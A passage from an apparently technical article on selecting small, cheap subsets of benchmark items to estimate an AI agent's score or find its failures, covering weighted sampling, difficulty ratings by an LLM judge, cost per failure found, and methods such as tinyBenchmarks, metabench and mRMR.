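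Aghababaeyan and colleagues score a subset by dividing the number of faults it reveals by the most it could have revealed, which is the smaller of its own size and the total number of faults. With 100 images, DeepGD scored between 39% and 59% on six combinations of network and dataset, while random selection scored between 10% and 14%. Most of that gain came from uncertainty. Selecting the images with the highest Gini scores alone reached between 28% and 56%. Diversity helped most on one combination, where DeepGD scored 42% and the Gini ranking 28%. On the other five, the difference was between zero and six points.

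This comparison is somewhat circular, because DeepGD looks for images that differ in their VGG-16 features and the faults are themselves clusters of VGG-16 features. To avoid this problem in a second experiment, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained each network with 300 of the chosen images and measured its accuracy on altered copies of the test images. DeepGD's choices gave the largest improvement in all six cases, beating the best rival by between 0.07 and 2.7 percentage points. These results support the method, though less impressively than the fault counts do.

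### Two aims that want different items

The date items also matter to a team that doesn't care about causes. They make up 8% of the full set, so failing them takes eight points off the agent's score. A 50-item subset chosen to reveal as many causes as possible might include only one date item. Failing it would take off only two points, so the subset's score would understate the effect of the date failures.

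The team has two aims: to estimate the score that the agent would get on all 500 items, and to find failures that someone can study and repair. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) connect these aims with an old distinction in software testing between operational testing, which estimates how reliably a system will work in use, and debug testing, which looks for things to fix. A sample that is good for operational testing contains failures in their ordinary proportion, so most of its tests pass and the developer learns little from them.

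The first premise of the argument for borrowing from regression testing was that the team can write its aim as a function of the subset and estimate it before the run. For the score, the function is the estimation error, the gap between the score on the subset and the score on the full set. Adding an item can increase this gap, so estimation error lacks the properties that the greedy guarantee needs. But if the team draws its items at random, it can calculate the likely size of the error in advance. Guerriero and colleagues give the standard formula for the variance of the estimate:

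(N − n)/(N − 1) × θ(1 − θ)/n

N is the number of items in the full set, n is the number drawn, and θ is the score on the full set. If the agent passes 73% of the 500 items, the pass rate estimated from a random 50 has a standard deviation of 6.0 percentage points. The team doesn't know θ exactly, but this hardly matters because the standard deviation can't exceed 6.7 points for any θ. With a typical error of six points, the team will notice a disastrous prompt in the weekly estimate but not one that lowers the pass rate slightly.

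When the aim is to find failures, the function is the number of failures in the subset, and the team needs a way to predict which items will fail.

### Why looking for failures distorts the score

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, point out that testing a model on the items it is least certain about will probably overstate its error, because those items tend to be harder than average. They use a remedy from survey statistics, drawing items at random but giving some a higher chance than others, and weighting each result in inverse proportion to that chance.

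Let π_i be the chance that item i enters the subset S, and let y_i be 1 if the agent fails the item and 0 if it passes. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the failure rate is

(1/N) × Σ y_i/π_i, summed over the items in S.

An item with a 10% chance of selection appears in one draw out of ten, and when it does, it counts ten times. On average it counts once, like every other item, so the estimate is unbiased.

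Suppose the team uses its records to divide the 500 items into 100 hard ones, of which the agent will fail 60, and 400 easy ones, of which it will fail 75. The true failure rate is 27%. The table shows what happens when the team draws 50 items, choosing at random within each group.

| Items drawn | Failures found, on average | Failure rate in the subset | Standard deviation of the weighted estimate |
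|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from the whole set | 13.5 | 27% | 6.0 points |
| 10 hard, 40 easy | 13.5 | 27% | 5.5 points |
| 25 hard, 25 easy | 19.7 | 39% | 6.3 points |
| 40 hard, 10 easy | 25.9 | 52% | 9.8 points |
| 50 hard | 30.0 | 60% | no unbiased estimate |

With 40 hard items and 10 easy ones, the raw failure rate is almost twice the true one. Weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this. Each hard item had a 40% chance and counts 2.5 times, and each easy item had a 2.5% chance and counts 40 times. The expected total is 24 × 2.5 + 1.875 × 40 = 135 failures, or 27% of 500. The weighted estimate is noisier, since one extra failure among the easy items moves it by eight percentage points.

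The most interesting row is the one with 25 of each, which finds nearly 50% more failures than plain random sampling with almost the same precision. The two aims conflict, but the conflict is mild over part of the range, and a team that records its selection probabilities can decide how much precision to give up to find more failures.

In the last row, the easy items had no chance of selection, and weighting cannot make up for items that never appear. The same is true of any fixed top-k rule, which ranks the items by predicted difficulty and takes the first k, so every π_i is either 1 or 0. If the agent fails 30 of the top 50, the raw failure rate is 60%, while the weighted formula gives 30/500, or 6%. The failure rate on the full set could be anywhere from 6%, if the agent passes all the other items, to 96%, if it fails them all. Replacing ten of the top 50 with ten items drawn at random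 from the remainder would make an unbiased estimate possible again.

The alternative is to predict the missing results. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses other models' past results to learn which items tend to pass or fail together. It runs a few items on the new model, predicts the results on the others, and averages over the full set. On the paper's benchmarks, this took 8 to 65 times fewer items than competing methods to get within one percentage point of the true result. The method can choose the most informative items because its estimate doesn't depend on random selection, but it requires the new model to behave like the old ones. If fewer than three earlier models resemble the new one, ProEval gives no estimate.

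### How well the weights work in practice

In principle, looking for failures can even improve the estimate. Kossen and colleagues note that if each item's chance of selection were proportional to its true loss, a single draw would give the total loss without error. Setting those probabilities would require already knowing the results, but good guesses should provide some of the benefit.

Guerriero and colleagues tried to both find errors and estimate accuracy with DeepEST. Each time it picks an image, there is an 80% probability that it favours those that resemble earlier picks with a high predicted risk. Otherwise it draws at random, so every image keeps some chance of selection. On image classifiers, DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise.

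The precision did not carry over to language models for code. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tested 13 ways of choosing items on 17 fine-tuned models and three classification tasks, one of which was to flag maintainability problems in code. With 200 items, the medians for that task were as follows.

| Method | Failures found | Error in the estimated accuracy |
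|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 79.8 | 3.4 points |
| DeepEST | 119.3 | 8.3 points |
| KCenterHT | 79.7 | 2.1 points |

Both methods in the lower rows used the same measure of risk, based on how close an item is to training examples with other labels. KCenterHT groups the items by risk and draws at random within each group. It improves the estimate but finds no more failures than chance, much like the row with 10 hard and 40 easy items in the earlier table. DeepEST finds more failures than chance but does not improve the estimate.

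Some weighted estimates were far less accurate than random sampling. When Asgari and colleagues set the selection probabilities by Gini score on a task about duplicated code, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate had a median error of 34.9 points, compared with 2.5 for random sampling. An item that the model seems sure about gets a tiny chance of selection and therefore a very large weight, so one confident mistake can badly distort the estimate. As *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes, importance weights correct the bias but add variance. The Hájek estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, can't go above 100%. It reduced the error under the same sampling design to 6.3 points, which was still more than twice the error of random sampling. A team that wants to favour likely failures should therefore set a minimum selection probability for every item,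 as the equal split between hard and easy items does.

### Fourteen strategies on ten agent benchmarks

Those experiments used classifiers, which give a probability for each label, but proprietary agents usually don't provide these probabilities. In November 2026, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues published *Evaluating More with Less*, the first study of both aims for agents, using only information about the tasks. They used published results for 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks, rather than running agents themselves, and calculated what each strategy would have found by running 10%, 20% or 50% of the tasks. Each agent is a full configuration, so the same model with a different framework counts as a separate agent.

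Of the 14 main strategies, one was random sampling. Seven came from regression testing and other black-box testing, and chose tasks by properties such as length, unusual features or dissimilar wording. The other six tried to pick the hardest tasks.

The two strategies that matter most are Category Partition and Factor-Based LLM-as-Judge. Category Partition sorts tasks into categories using available information, such as the software project a task comes from, its length, and whether it includes an error trace. It then cycles through the categories, taking the longest remaining task from each. Factor-Based LLM-as-Judge uses a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, to rate each task from 1 to 4 on five aspects of difficulty. For coding tasks, these include how hard it is to find the faulty code and how large the fix is likely to be. The strategy puts the ratings on a common scale, adds them up, and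 takes the tasks with the highest totals. The judge has no access to any agent's results or the correct answer.

Asgari and colleagues included another baseline, Historical Mid-Range, which does use the results of other agents. It picks the tasks whose pass rates among those agents are closest to 50%.

The table gives medians across agents when each strategy runs 20% of the tasks. "Judge" is Factor-Based LLM-as-Judge.

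| Benchmark | Tasks | Agents | Score error in points: random | Score error in points: Category Partition | Failures found: random | Failures found: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 13 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 27.4 | 53.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software repair) | 296 | 13 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 26.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 607 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 88.6 | 109.0 |
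| SWE-bench Mini (50 of the Verified tasks) | 50 | 28 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 13 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 37.2 | 53.0 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command line) | 89 | 101 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 11.2 | 15.0 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 26 | 10.8 | 13.0 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 38 | 9.3 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| GAIA (general assistant) | 164 | 32 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 17.1 | 23.0 |
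| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 240 | 22 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 30.3 | 44.0 |

Category Partition estimated the score with the lowest median error on five benchmarks. Judged difficulty found more failures than random sampling on all ten, and some version of the LLM judge found the most, or tied for the most, on nine. The exception was SWE-bench Multilingual, where a simple difficulty score computed from features of the task text found 27.0 failures and the best versions of the judge found 26.0. Repeating the judging with the much older GPT-4o mini gave a similar overall pattern.

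No strategy was good at both aims. Scores on the tasks the judge picked were off by 13 to 29 points, as expected from a top-k rule without weights. Historical Mid-Range was mostly poor at both aims. It is meant to select tasks that separate one agent from another, which is a third aim.

The evidence for judged difficulty is stronger than the evidence for Category Partition. On SWE-bench Verified, Category Partition creates 89 categories, 30 of which contain a single task, while the five largest hold 35.4% of the benchmark. The first round takes one task from each category, so a subset of 100 includes at most ten tasks from the five largest. The subset is therefore far from representative, and the strategy applies no weights to correct this. It also takes the longest tasks first, although longer tasks can be much harder. In one large category of issues from the Django project, Claude 4.5 Sonnet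 failed 15.3% of the shortest tasks and 50% of the longest. The estimate on SWE-bench Verified was good, but the method doesn't guarantee this, and the estimate on USACO was off by 13.8 points.

The comparison with random sampling also slightly favours Category Partition. A random strategy's figure is an average over 100 draws, while Category Partition produces one subset per benchmark, which can do well by chance. With a failure rate of 27.2%, the variance formula implies that about one random draw in three would come within 1.8 points of a given agent's score on SWE-bench Verified. Asgari and colleagues report that Category Partition's advantage over random sampling is statistically significant across 298 agent-benchmark pairs. But all the agents on a benchmark share the same subset, so the pairs involve only ten subsets, and Category Partition's median error was lower on seven of them.

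Its advantage does not last as the budget grows, either. On SWE-bench Verified, its error was 3.2 points with 10% of the tasks, 1.8 with 20% and 2.8 with 50%, while the error of random sampling fell steadily from 5.0 to 3.3 to 1.6. The variance formula predicts average errors of 4.8, 3.2 and 1.6 points for random sampling, almost exactly what the study found. This predictability helps a team that has no full run to check its subset against.

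Selecting by judged difficulty still found more failures at every budget on SWE-bench Verified: 29.0 against 14.1 at 10%, and 94.0 against 68.6 at 50%. The study didn't group these failed tasks by cause, so the 53 failures at the 20% budget could come from 50 faults or from five.

### Failures per dollar

Comparing subsets with the same number of tasks is fair only if each task takes about the same resources to run. In software testing, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) show in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that one way of building test sets can look better than another simply because it produces larger sets. They call for comparisons that account for size, using the number of tests as a proxy for the resources needed. This proxy fails for agents because hard tasks take more steps and use more tokens.

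Asgari and colleagues report what each strategy's tasks cost to run. On SWE-bench Verified, the full benchmark costs $225, a random 20% of the tasks costs $45, and the 20% that the judge rates hardest costs $80. With cost and failures as the two objectives, eight of the 15 strategies are on the Pareto front at the 20% budget.

| Strategy on the front | Cost | Failures found | Failures per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
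| TF-IDF Diversity, original text | $41 | 22.7 | 55 |
| TF-IDF Diversity, extra weight on code | $44 | 24.7 | 56 |
| Random sampling | $45 | 27.4 | 61 |
| Category Partition | $47 | 29.0 | 62 |
| Round Robin | $57 | 40.7 | 71 |
| LLM-as-Judge with Diversity | $73 | 46.0 | 63 |
| Factor-Based LLM-as-Judge with Diversity | $77 | 51.1 | 66 |
| Factor-Based LLM-as-Judge | $80 | 53.0 | 66 |

(TF-IDF Diversity picks tasks whose wording differs most from those already chosen. Round Robin groups tasks by similarity and takes one from each group in turn, starting with those that have varied wording or an error trace.)

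For the same number of tasks, selecting by judged difficulty finds 53 failures at a cost of $80, and random sampling finds 27.4 at a cost of $45. That is 93% more failures per task. Spending the full $80 on random tasks would find about 49 failures (27.4 × 80/45), so judged difficulty finds only about 9% more per dollar.

Even the 9% is uncertain. The costs are rounded to whole dollars, and rounding alone could put the true figure anywhere from 7% to 11%. The figures are also medians across 13 agents, and a ratio of medians can differ from the typical agent's ratio. This may matter little here, since one agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, matches most of the medians, with $225 for the full benchmark, 27.4 failures with random sampling and 53.0 with judged difficulty. It is unclear from the study whether its judged tasks also cost $80.

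Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge to rate all 500 tasks added $8.09. If the team charges this to a single run, the total is $88. Random sampling would find about 54 failures for the same money, so the advantage disappears. If the team reuses the ratings every week for a year, they cost about 16 cents a week. GPT-4o mini rated the same tasks for 21 cents in total.

Round Robin needs no judge and finds more failures per dollar than any other strategy on this front. Its cost is limited to $57 only because the comparison fixes the number of tasks at 100. With half the benchmark, it costs $132 and finds 87.8 failures. Linear interpolation between these two points gives about 55 failures for $80, slightly ahead of judged difficulty. A team limited by budget should compare strategies at equal cost and let the number of tasks vary.

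On SWE-bench Multilingual, judged difficulty finds fewer failures per dollar than random sampling. It finds 26.0 failures for $61, while random sampling finds 19.0 for $37, or about 31 for $61 at the same rate. The simple difficulty score finds the most failures per dollar on that benchmark, with 27.0 for $40, but on SWE-bench Verified it finds fewer per dollar than random sampling. Round Robin is ahead of random sampling on both benchmarks, by about 17% on Verified and 5% on Multilingual.

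The team with 500 items has $80 a week, which covers 10% of a full run. On SWE-bench Verified, with 10% of the full-run budget, the tasks the judge picks cost nearly twice the average, and 58% of them fail. If the team's items behave similarly, $80 would pay for about 27 of the hardest items and reveal 15 or 16 failures. The same $80 would pay for about 50 random items, which would reveal about 14 failures and also give an unbiased estimate of the score.

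## What replaces code coverage when the system is a language model

Statement coverage is useful because a test cannot reveal a fault in a statement it never executes, although executing the statement doesn't guarantee that the fault will show. The source code also supplies the list of requirements, so two testers who measure the same suite get the same figure.

A language model has source code too, but measuring how much of it the tests cover is almost no help in evaluating the model. The code mostly multiplies the input by large tables of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Almost any prompt executes nearly all of that code, so the first evaluation item would bring coverage close to 100% and the other 499 would add very little. The model's abilities depend on the weights, and there is no list of which weights are responsible for date arithmetic. A team can still measure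 coverage of the ordinary code in its agent framework, such as the file editor, but this only helps find faults in the framework.

Researchers who test neural networks tried counting neurons instead of statements. A neuron is one of the small units whose outputs the network computes to reach its answer, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. Statement coverage is useful because a test must run a faulty statement to reveal the fault, but a neural network's wrong answer has no single faulty neuron that a test must activate. Vasilescu and colleagues cite five papers for the finding that neuron coverage correlates only weakly with fault detection. Teams that use a proprietary model also can't measure neuron coverage, because they can't see the model's neurons.

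The remaining options are to look at the items themselves or at how earlier models performed on them. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) surveyed 119 papers on reducing LLM benchmarks and gave each paper one main label.

| Family | Papers | What guides the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based | 10 | The items' text, categories or ratings |
| Historical-response | 26 | Results of earlier models on the same items |
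| Target-conditioned | 15 | A cheap signal from the model under test, such as a short trial run |
| Cross-benchmark | 14 | Relations between several benchmarks |
| Adaptive item selection | 21 | Each new result, which determines the next item |
| Sequential decision and stopping | 15 | Interim results, which determine when to stop |
| Analysis and foundations | 18 | No selection method; these papers study redundancy and reliability |

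Ling and colleagues define the common problem as running a cheaper subset and using it to estimate the full result with an error of at most ε. Error and cost are then two objectives, and each value of ε corresponds to one point on their Pareto front. The full result is usually a score or a ranking, so most of this work is designed to estimate the score rather than to find failures.

### Stand-ins based on content

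The simplest substitute for code coverage treats each category of items as a requirement. A subset's coverage is the share of categories from which it includes at least one item. This measure needs no earlier evaluation results, but it depends on how people choose the categories. A team can raise coverage from 50% to 100% by merging categories, whereas a tester can't raise code coverage by merging program statements.

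Vasilescu and colleagues tried to make the choice less arbitrary for spreadsheet agents. They built a taxonomy from published benchmarks and the experience of Microsoft's Excel Agent team. Its dimensions include table size, header type, data cleanliness, the workbook's subject, the clarity of the instruction and the operations required. Their selection method adds one task at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a prediction of the full score. When several tasks are nearly tied, it chooses the one that adds the most variety. This tie-breaker widened coverage with little or no loss of accuracy, and it often improved predictions for agent configurations not used in the selection. Teams at Microsoft have also used the taxonomy to find kinds of work that users request but the benchmark omits, much as a tester uses a coverage report.

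Text embeddings avoid the need for a taxonomy. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph with one node per prompt and a line between any two prompts whose embeddings are closer than a threshold. It then looks for the largest set of prompts with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set.

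The largest set of prompts without near-duplicates covers the benchmark in the sense that every prompt outside the set has a close neighbour inside it. A prompt with no such neighbour could be added to make the set larger. Test-suite minimisation instead looks for the smallest set that covers everything, so a team that wants the fewest items should solve set cover on the same graph.

With mild thresholds, the method removed between 64% and 82% of the prompts, and the ranking of 66 models on the remaining prompts had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with the full ranking. Random subsets of the same size preserved the ranking about as well. Removing the same share of 500 items would leave 90 to 180, which is more than $80 a week pays for. Harsher thresholds removed more prompts, but the correlation fell to between 0.67 and 0.81.

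The chosen subsets were more evenly spread over categories than most random ones. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the share of mathematics prompts fell from 12.5% to 6.4%, and biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. This helps a team that wants breadth, but it makes the subset's unweighted average a poor estimate of the score on the full benchmark.

Kjorvezir and colleagues also checked whether prompts with similar embeddings can replace one another. Such prompts tend to share a category and difficulty level, but they are not interchangeable for models. For example, two questions about leap years can look almost identical but need different steps to solve.

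*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes items by what they demand of the model. GPT-4o rated every item from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences.

1. It compresses the 16 ratings to three numbers and groups items with similar values.
2. It picks one item from each group and runs the new model on these.
3. It averages the results, weighting each item by the size of its group.
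4. It fits a curve for each demand that relates the rating to the chance of passing, and uses the curves to predict the results on the items it did not run.
5. It combines the two estimates.

With 0.5% of the items in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of six benchmarks, the estimated scores were off by 2.9 percentage points on average. The ratings do not depend on earlier models' results on the items, so a team can use the method on a new set of items straight away.

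### A response matrix with two identical columns

The larger group of methods uses data on which models passed the items, not the items' content. Suppose five models have attempted four coding items: fixing a typo, a date bug, a currency-rounding bug and a bug in multithreaded code.

| Model | Typo | Dates | Currency | Threads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
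| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The columns for dates and currency are identical, so the currency item looks redundant. If the team drops it and counts the dates item twice, the score becomes (typo + 2 × dates + threads)/4, which matches the full four-item score for all five models. Without the double weight, a plain average of the three remaining items would give models 2 and 3 the same score of 67%, although their true scores are 75% and 50%.

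If a sixth model passes the typo and dates items and fails the other two, its true score is 50%, but the formula gives 75%. A similar error occurs when a regression causes two items that used to give the same result to give different ones. For example, if a new prompt makes model 1's agent round currencies wrongly, its score on the full set would drop from 100% to 75%, but the reduced set would still show 100%.

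Coverage doesn't depend on other programs in this way. In the five-test suite from the beginning, t5 exercises only r5, which t3 also exercises. A tester can establish this by running both tests once on one version of the program, and no result from another program could change it. (The two tests may still reveal different faults, so coverage remains a surrogate for fault detection.) The evidence that the currency item is redundant comes from five models, and results from a sixth can overturn it. Ling and colleagues likewise write that redundancy "depends on the evaluated models and the target result".

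A small response matrix also makes items look more redundant than they are. Five models can produce only 2⁵ = 32 different columns. After a year of quarterly runs, the team with 500 items has four full runs, which allow only 16. At least 484 items would duplicate one of the others, even if the tasks had nothing in common. The team could keep 16 items, weight each by the number of items that share its column, and reproduce all four past scores exactly, but this would be no evidence that those items could predict the fifth score.

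More rows help, but at $800 each they are expensive for a team with private items. Bean and colleagues list three well-known methods, of which Anchor Points uses at least ten earlier models, tinyBenchmarks uses 319 and metabench uses more than 5,000. Those matrices would cost the team at least $8,000, about $255,000 and more than $4 million respectively. For public benchmarks, researchers can download the results from leaderboards.

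### Anchor Points and item response theory

Much of this work began with Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, both from 2024. Anchor Points groups items that have similar columns in the response matrix and runs one representative of each group. It estimates the full score by weighting each representative by its group's size. With three groups, it would put dates and currency together in the matrix above and produce the same formula, with the double weight.

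tinyBenchmarks first replaces each column with a few numbers, using item response theory. Psychologists developed this theory for school and aptitude tests, where the same questions go to many people of different ability. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model passes an item is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability. The discrimination α says how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability, and β says how much ability the item requires. A model with θ = β/α has a 50% chance. Fitting the formula to a response matrix gives an ability for every model and an α and β for every item. (tinyBenchmarks allows several kinds of ability, so θ and α can be lists of numbers.)

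The method groups items with similar α and β, runs one from each group, and estimates the full score in two ways. The first is a weighted average of the results, as in Anchor Points. The second estimates the new model's ability from those results and uses the formula to predict the results on the other items. The final estimate combines the two, with less weight on the second if the formula's past predictions were biased. With 100 items, it was within about two percentage points of the full score on average.

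Item response theory also measures how useful an item is by its Fisher information, which is how much the result is expected to narrow down the estimate of ability. For the formula above, this equals α²p(1 − p). The table shows three invented items for a model with θ = 1.

| Item | α | β | Chance of passing | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, at the model's level | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
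| Sharp, far too easy | 2 | −4 | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| Blunt, at the model's level | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.06 |

One item of the first kind gives as much information as 16 of the blunt ones or about 100 of the easy ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes how metabench uses this difference to choose items. Metabench divides the range of abilities into one band for each item it will keep, then picks the most informative item for each band. This keeps less than 3% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with an average error of about 1.5 points.

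Fisher information has two drawbacks for regression testing. First, an item that the current agent nearly always passes has almost no Fisher information, yet Anthropic advises that a regression eval should consist mostly of such items, because a failure on one means that something has probably broken. Second, adding up the information from different items assumes that their results are statistically independent once ability is known. The dates and currency items would get the same α and β and count as two separate sources of information, although the second has never added any new information.

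### Searching for the best subset

EssenceBench (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*) searches for a subset directly, and is the closest of these methods to Yoo and Harman's genetic algorithm. It first removes items whose text or results closely match those of an earlier item in the list. A genetic algorithm then searches the remaining items, using the same kind of strings as NSGA-II and adjusting each string to contain exactly k ones, where k is the number of items to keep. To score a candidate subset, it uses some models to fit a curve that predicts the full pass rate from the subset's pass rate, and measures the curve's error on other models. Finally, EssenceBench repeats the search within groups of items that had high, low or mixed weights in the best subsets.

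The table gives prediction errors in percentage points on two of the paper's five benchmarks, the mathematics set GSM8K and the knowledge test MMLU.

| Items kept | GSM8K: random | GSM8K: metabench | GSM8K: EssenceBench | MMLU: random | MMLU: metabench | MMLU: EssenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.69 | 3.53 | 2.77 | 3.50 | 2.43 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 2.85 | 2.43 | 1.67 | 2.29 | 2.09 | 1.83 |
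| 200 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 0.86 | 1.91 | 1.53 | 1.11 |
| 500 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 1.17 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Unlike NSGA-II, EssenceBench has a single objective and returns one subset for each k. Running it for several values of k gives a front of size against error, along which each added item reduces error by less. With 500 items, its error is 61% lower than metabench's on GSM8K and 40% lower on MMLU. With 50 items, the most the team can run, it is 22% lower on GSM8K and less than 1% lower on MMLU.

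Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, studied an objective that is closer to coverage. It has the name facility location because it comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer is near one. For a subset A, the value is

F(A) = Σ_j max r_ij, with the maximum over the i in A

where r_ij is the correlation between i and j, with negative values set to zero. Each j thus gets credit for its best stand-in in the subset. If every r_ij were either 0 or 1, F would count the covered requirements, so facility location is coverage with partial credit. In the matrix of five models, choosing the dates item gives 1 for dates, 1 for currency, 0.41 for typo and 0.17 for threads. Adding currency then contributes nothing, while adding either of the other two contributes 0.83.

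Like coverage, facility location is monotone and submodular, so the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value.

Smola used facility location to choose whole benchmarks and predict a model's scores on the rest. In results from 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, five chosen subjects explained 92% of the variance in the other scores. Five random subjects explained 89%, because a model that is good at one subject tends to be good at most of them. On a sparser table of 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, facility location explained 61% and random choice 56%. On a third table, where few models shared any scores, no method was significantly better than chance.

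Entropy, an alternative objective from information theory, did worse in about half of the comparisons and significantly better in none. At each step, it tends to add the benchmark that the chosen ones predict worst. That benchmark may be unlike any other, in which case its score would not help predict the rest. This is a flaw when the aim is to predict scores, but a team looking for failures might want such a benchmark because no other would reveal the same failures.

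### The problem as feature selection and regression

Bowyer and colleagues argue that all methods of this kind solve a standard statistical problem in two stages. They treat each earlier model as a data point and each item as a feature, as Vasilescu and colleagues do with spreadsheet tasks. The first stage selects a few features, and the second fits a regression that predicts the full score from them.

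The first stage uses a greedy rule called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). The rule relies on mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It first picks the item with the highest mutual information with the full score. Then, for each remaining item, it divides the item's mutual information with the full score by its average mutual information with the items already chosen, and picks the item with the highest ratio.

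In the five-model matrix, dates, currency and threads tie for first place. If the rule takes dates, the second step looks like this.

| Candidate | Bits about the full score | Bits shared with dates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.72 | 0.17 | 4.2 |
| Currency | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Threads | 0.97 | 0.02 | 49 |

Threads comes next, then typo, and currency comes last. (These figures treat the five scores as five separate categories. With real data, the method estimates the information from the nearest neighbours of each score.)

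In the second stage, Bowyer and colleagues use ridge regression, which gives every chosen item a weight but keeps the weights small, so that a few unusual models cannot distort them. Their best version also gives a weight to each pair of items. They compared the methods on seven benchmarks, using 30 earlier models and 10% of the items.

| How the method chooses items | How it predicts the score | Root-mean-square error |
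|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 3.5 points |
| Anchor Points | Weighted average | 4.9 points |
| tinyBenchmarks | Weighted average and item response theory | 2.4 points |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Regression with pairs | 2.3 points |
| mRMR | Regression without pairs | 2.2 points |
| mRMR | Regression with pairs | 1.9 points |

The prediction stage matters a great deal. Anchor Points does worse than a random sample here, but Bowyer and colleagues found that regression on the same items greatly improved its results. Choosing items carefully gains only 0.4 points over the best of 10,000 random subsets when both use the same regression. These results are all for new models that resemble the earlier ones.

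### Items or money

Few of these methods consider the resources needed to run each item. The errors in the next table were measured on different benchmarks and with different metrics, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it looks for | Subset size | Error | Treatment of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales++ (Bean and colleagues) | One item from each group with similar demands | 0.5% | 2.9 points, mean absolute | Counts LLM calls |
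| Independent sets (Kjorvezir and colleagues) | The most items with no two alike | 18–36% | Rank correlation of 0.97–0.98 | Counts items |
| Anchor Points | One item from each group with similar results | 10% | 4.9 points, root mean square | Counts items |
| tinyBenchmarks | One item from each group with similar α and β | 100 items | About 2 points, mean absolute | Counts items |
| metabench | The most informative item for each level of ability | Under 3% | About 1.5 points, root mean square | Counts items |
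| EssenceBench (Wang and colleagues) | The lowest prediction error | 50 items | 2.3–2.8 points, root mean square | Counts items |
| mRMR (Bowyer and colleagues) | Much information about the score, little overlap | 10% | 1.9 points, root mean square | Counts items |
| Facility location (Smola) | A good stand-in for every benchmark | 5 of 57 subjects | 92% of variance explained | Accepts a budget in questions or tokens |

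None of them treats money as an objective in Yoo and Harman's sense, with a Pareto front that shows what each extra dollar buys. Bean and colleagues partly address this with a formula for the total number of calls, km + ℓN, where m is the number of models to test, k the number of chosen items, N the number of items in the full set, and ℓ the number of rating calls per item. With 16 ratings for each of 500 items, the team would make 8,000 calls before testing anything. The formula counts all calls equally, so it equates these ratings with 160 weekly runs of 50 items, even though a rating is one short answer and an agent's call can take dozens of steps. If each rating cost as much as Asgari and colleagues paid for judging one task, about 1.6 cents, the 8,000 ratings would cost about $130, or less than two weekly budgets.

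Smola treats cost as a limit and runs the additional greedy algorithm within that budget, with facility location in place of coverage. The method then keeps either this result or the best single benchmark that fits the budget, whichever is better. This guarantees about 32% of the best possible value, half the guarantee without costs. Accounting for cost made a large difference when the budget was small. MMLU's subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions each. With a budget of 1% of all questions, the selection made with costs included explained 84% of the variance. The selection made without them used the budget on large subjects and explained 37%.

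The number of questions in a benchmark can be a poor guide to how many tokens it uses. Smola compared the two on three collections from the HELM leaderboard and found a rank correlation of 0.83 on one collection but only 0.33 and 0.14 on the other two.

A price per item would also determine which of two duplicates to keep. Suppose a call on the dates item costs $0.80 and a call on the currency item costs $3.20. Anchor Points and mRMR would not favour either item, since the two items have identical columns. Facility location with a budget in dollars would keep the dates item because it is cheaper.

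## What a reduced set misses after the system changes

Dropping the currency item from the five-model matrix is safe only if records from earlier versions predict the next version's results, which is the second premise. Researchers in both fields have tested this premise by choosing a subset using old results and checking it against new ones.

### Reduced suites in software

Early experiments on reduced test suites found very different losses in fault detection. In the 1990s, Wong and colleagues removed between 9% and 68% of the tests and lost 0.19% to 6.55% of the fault detection. Rothermel and colleagues later removed about 80% of the tests and lost about 48% of the fault detection.

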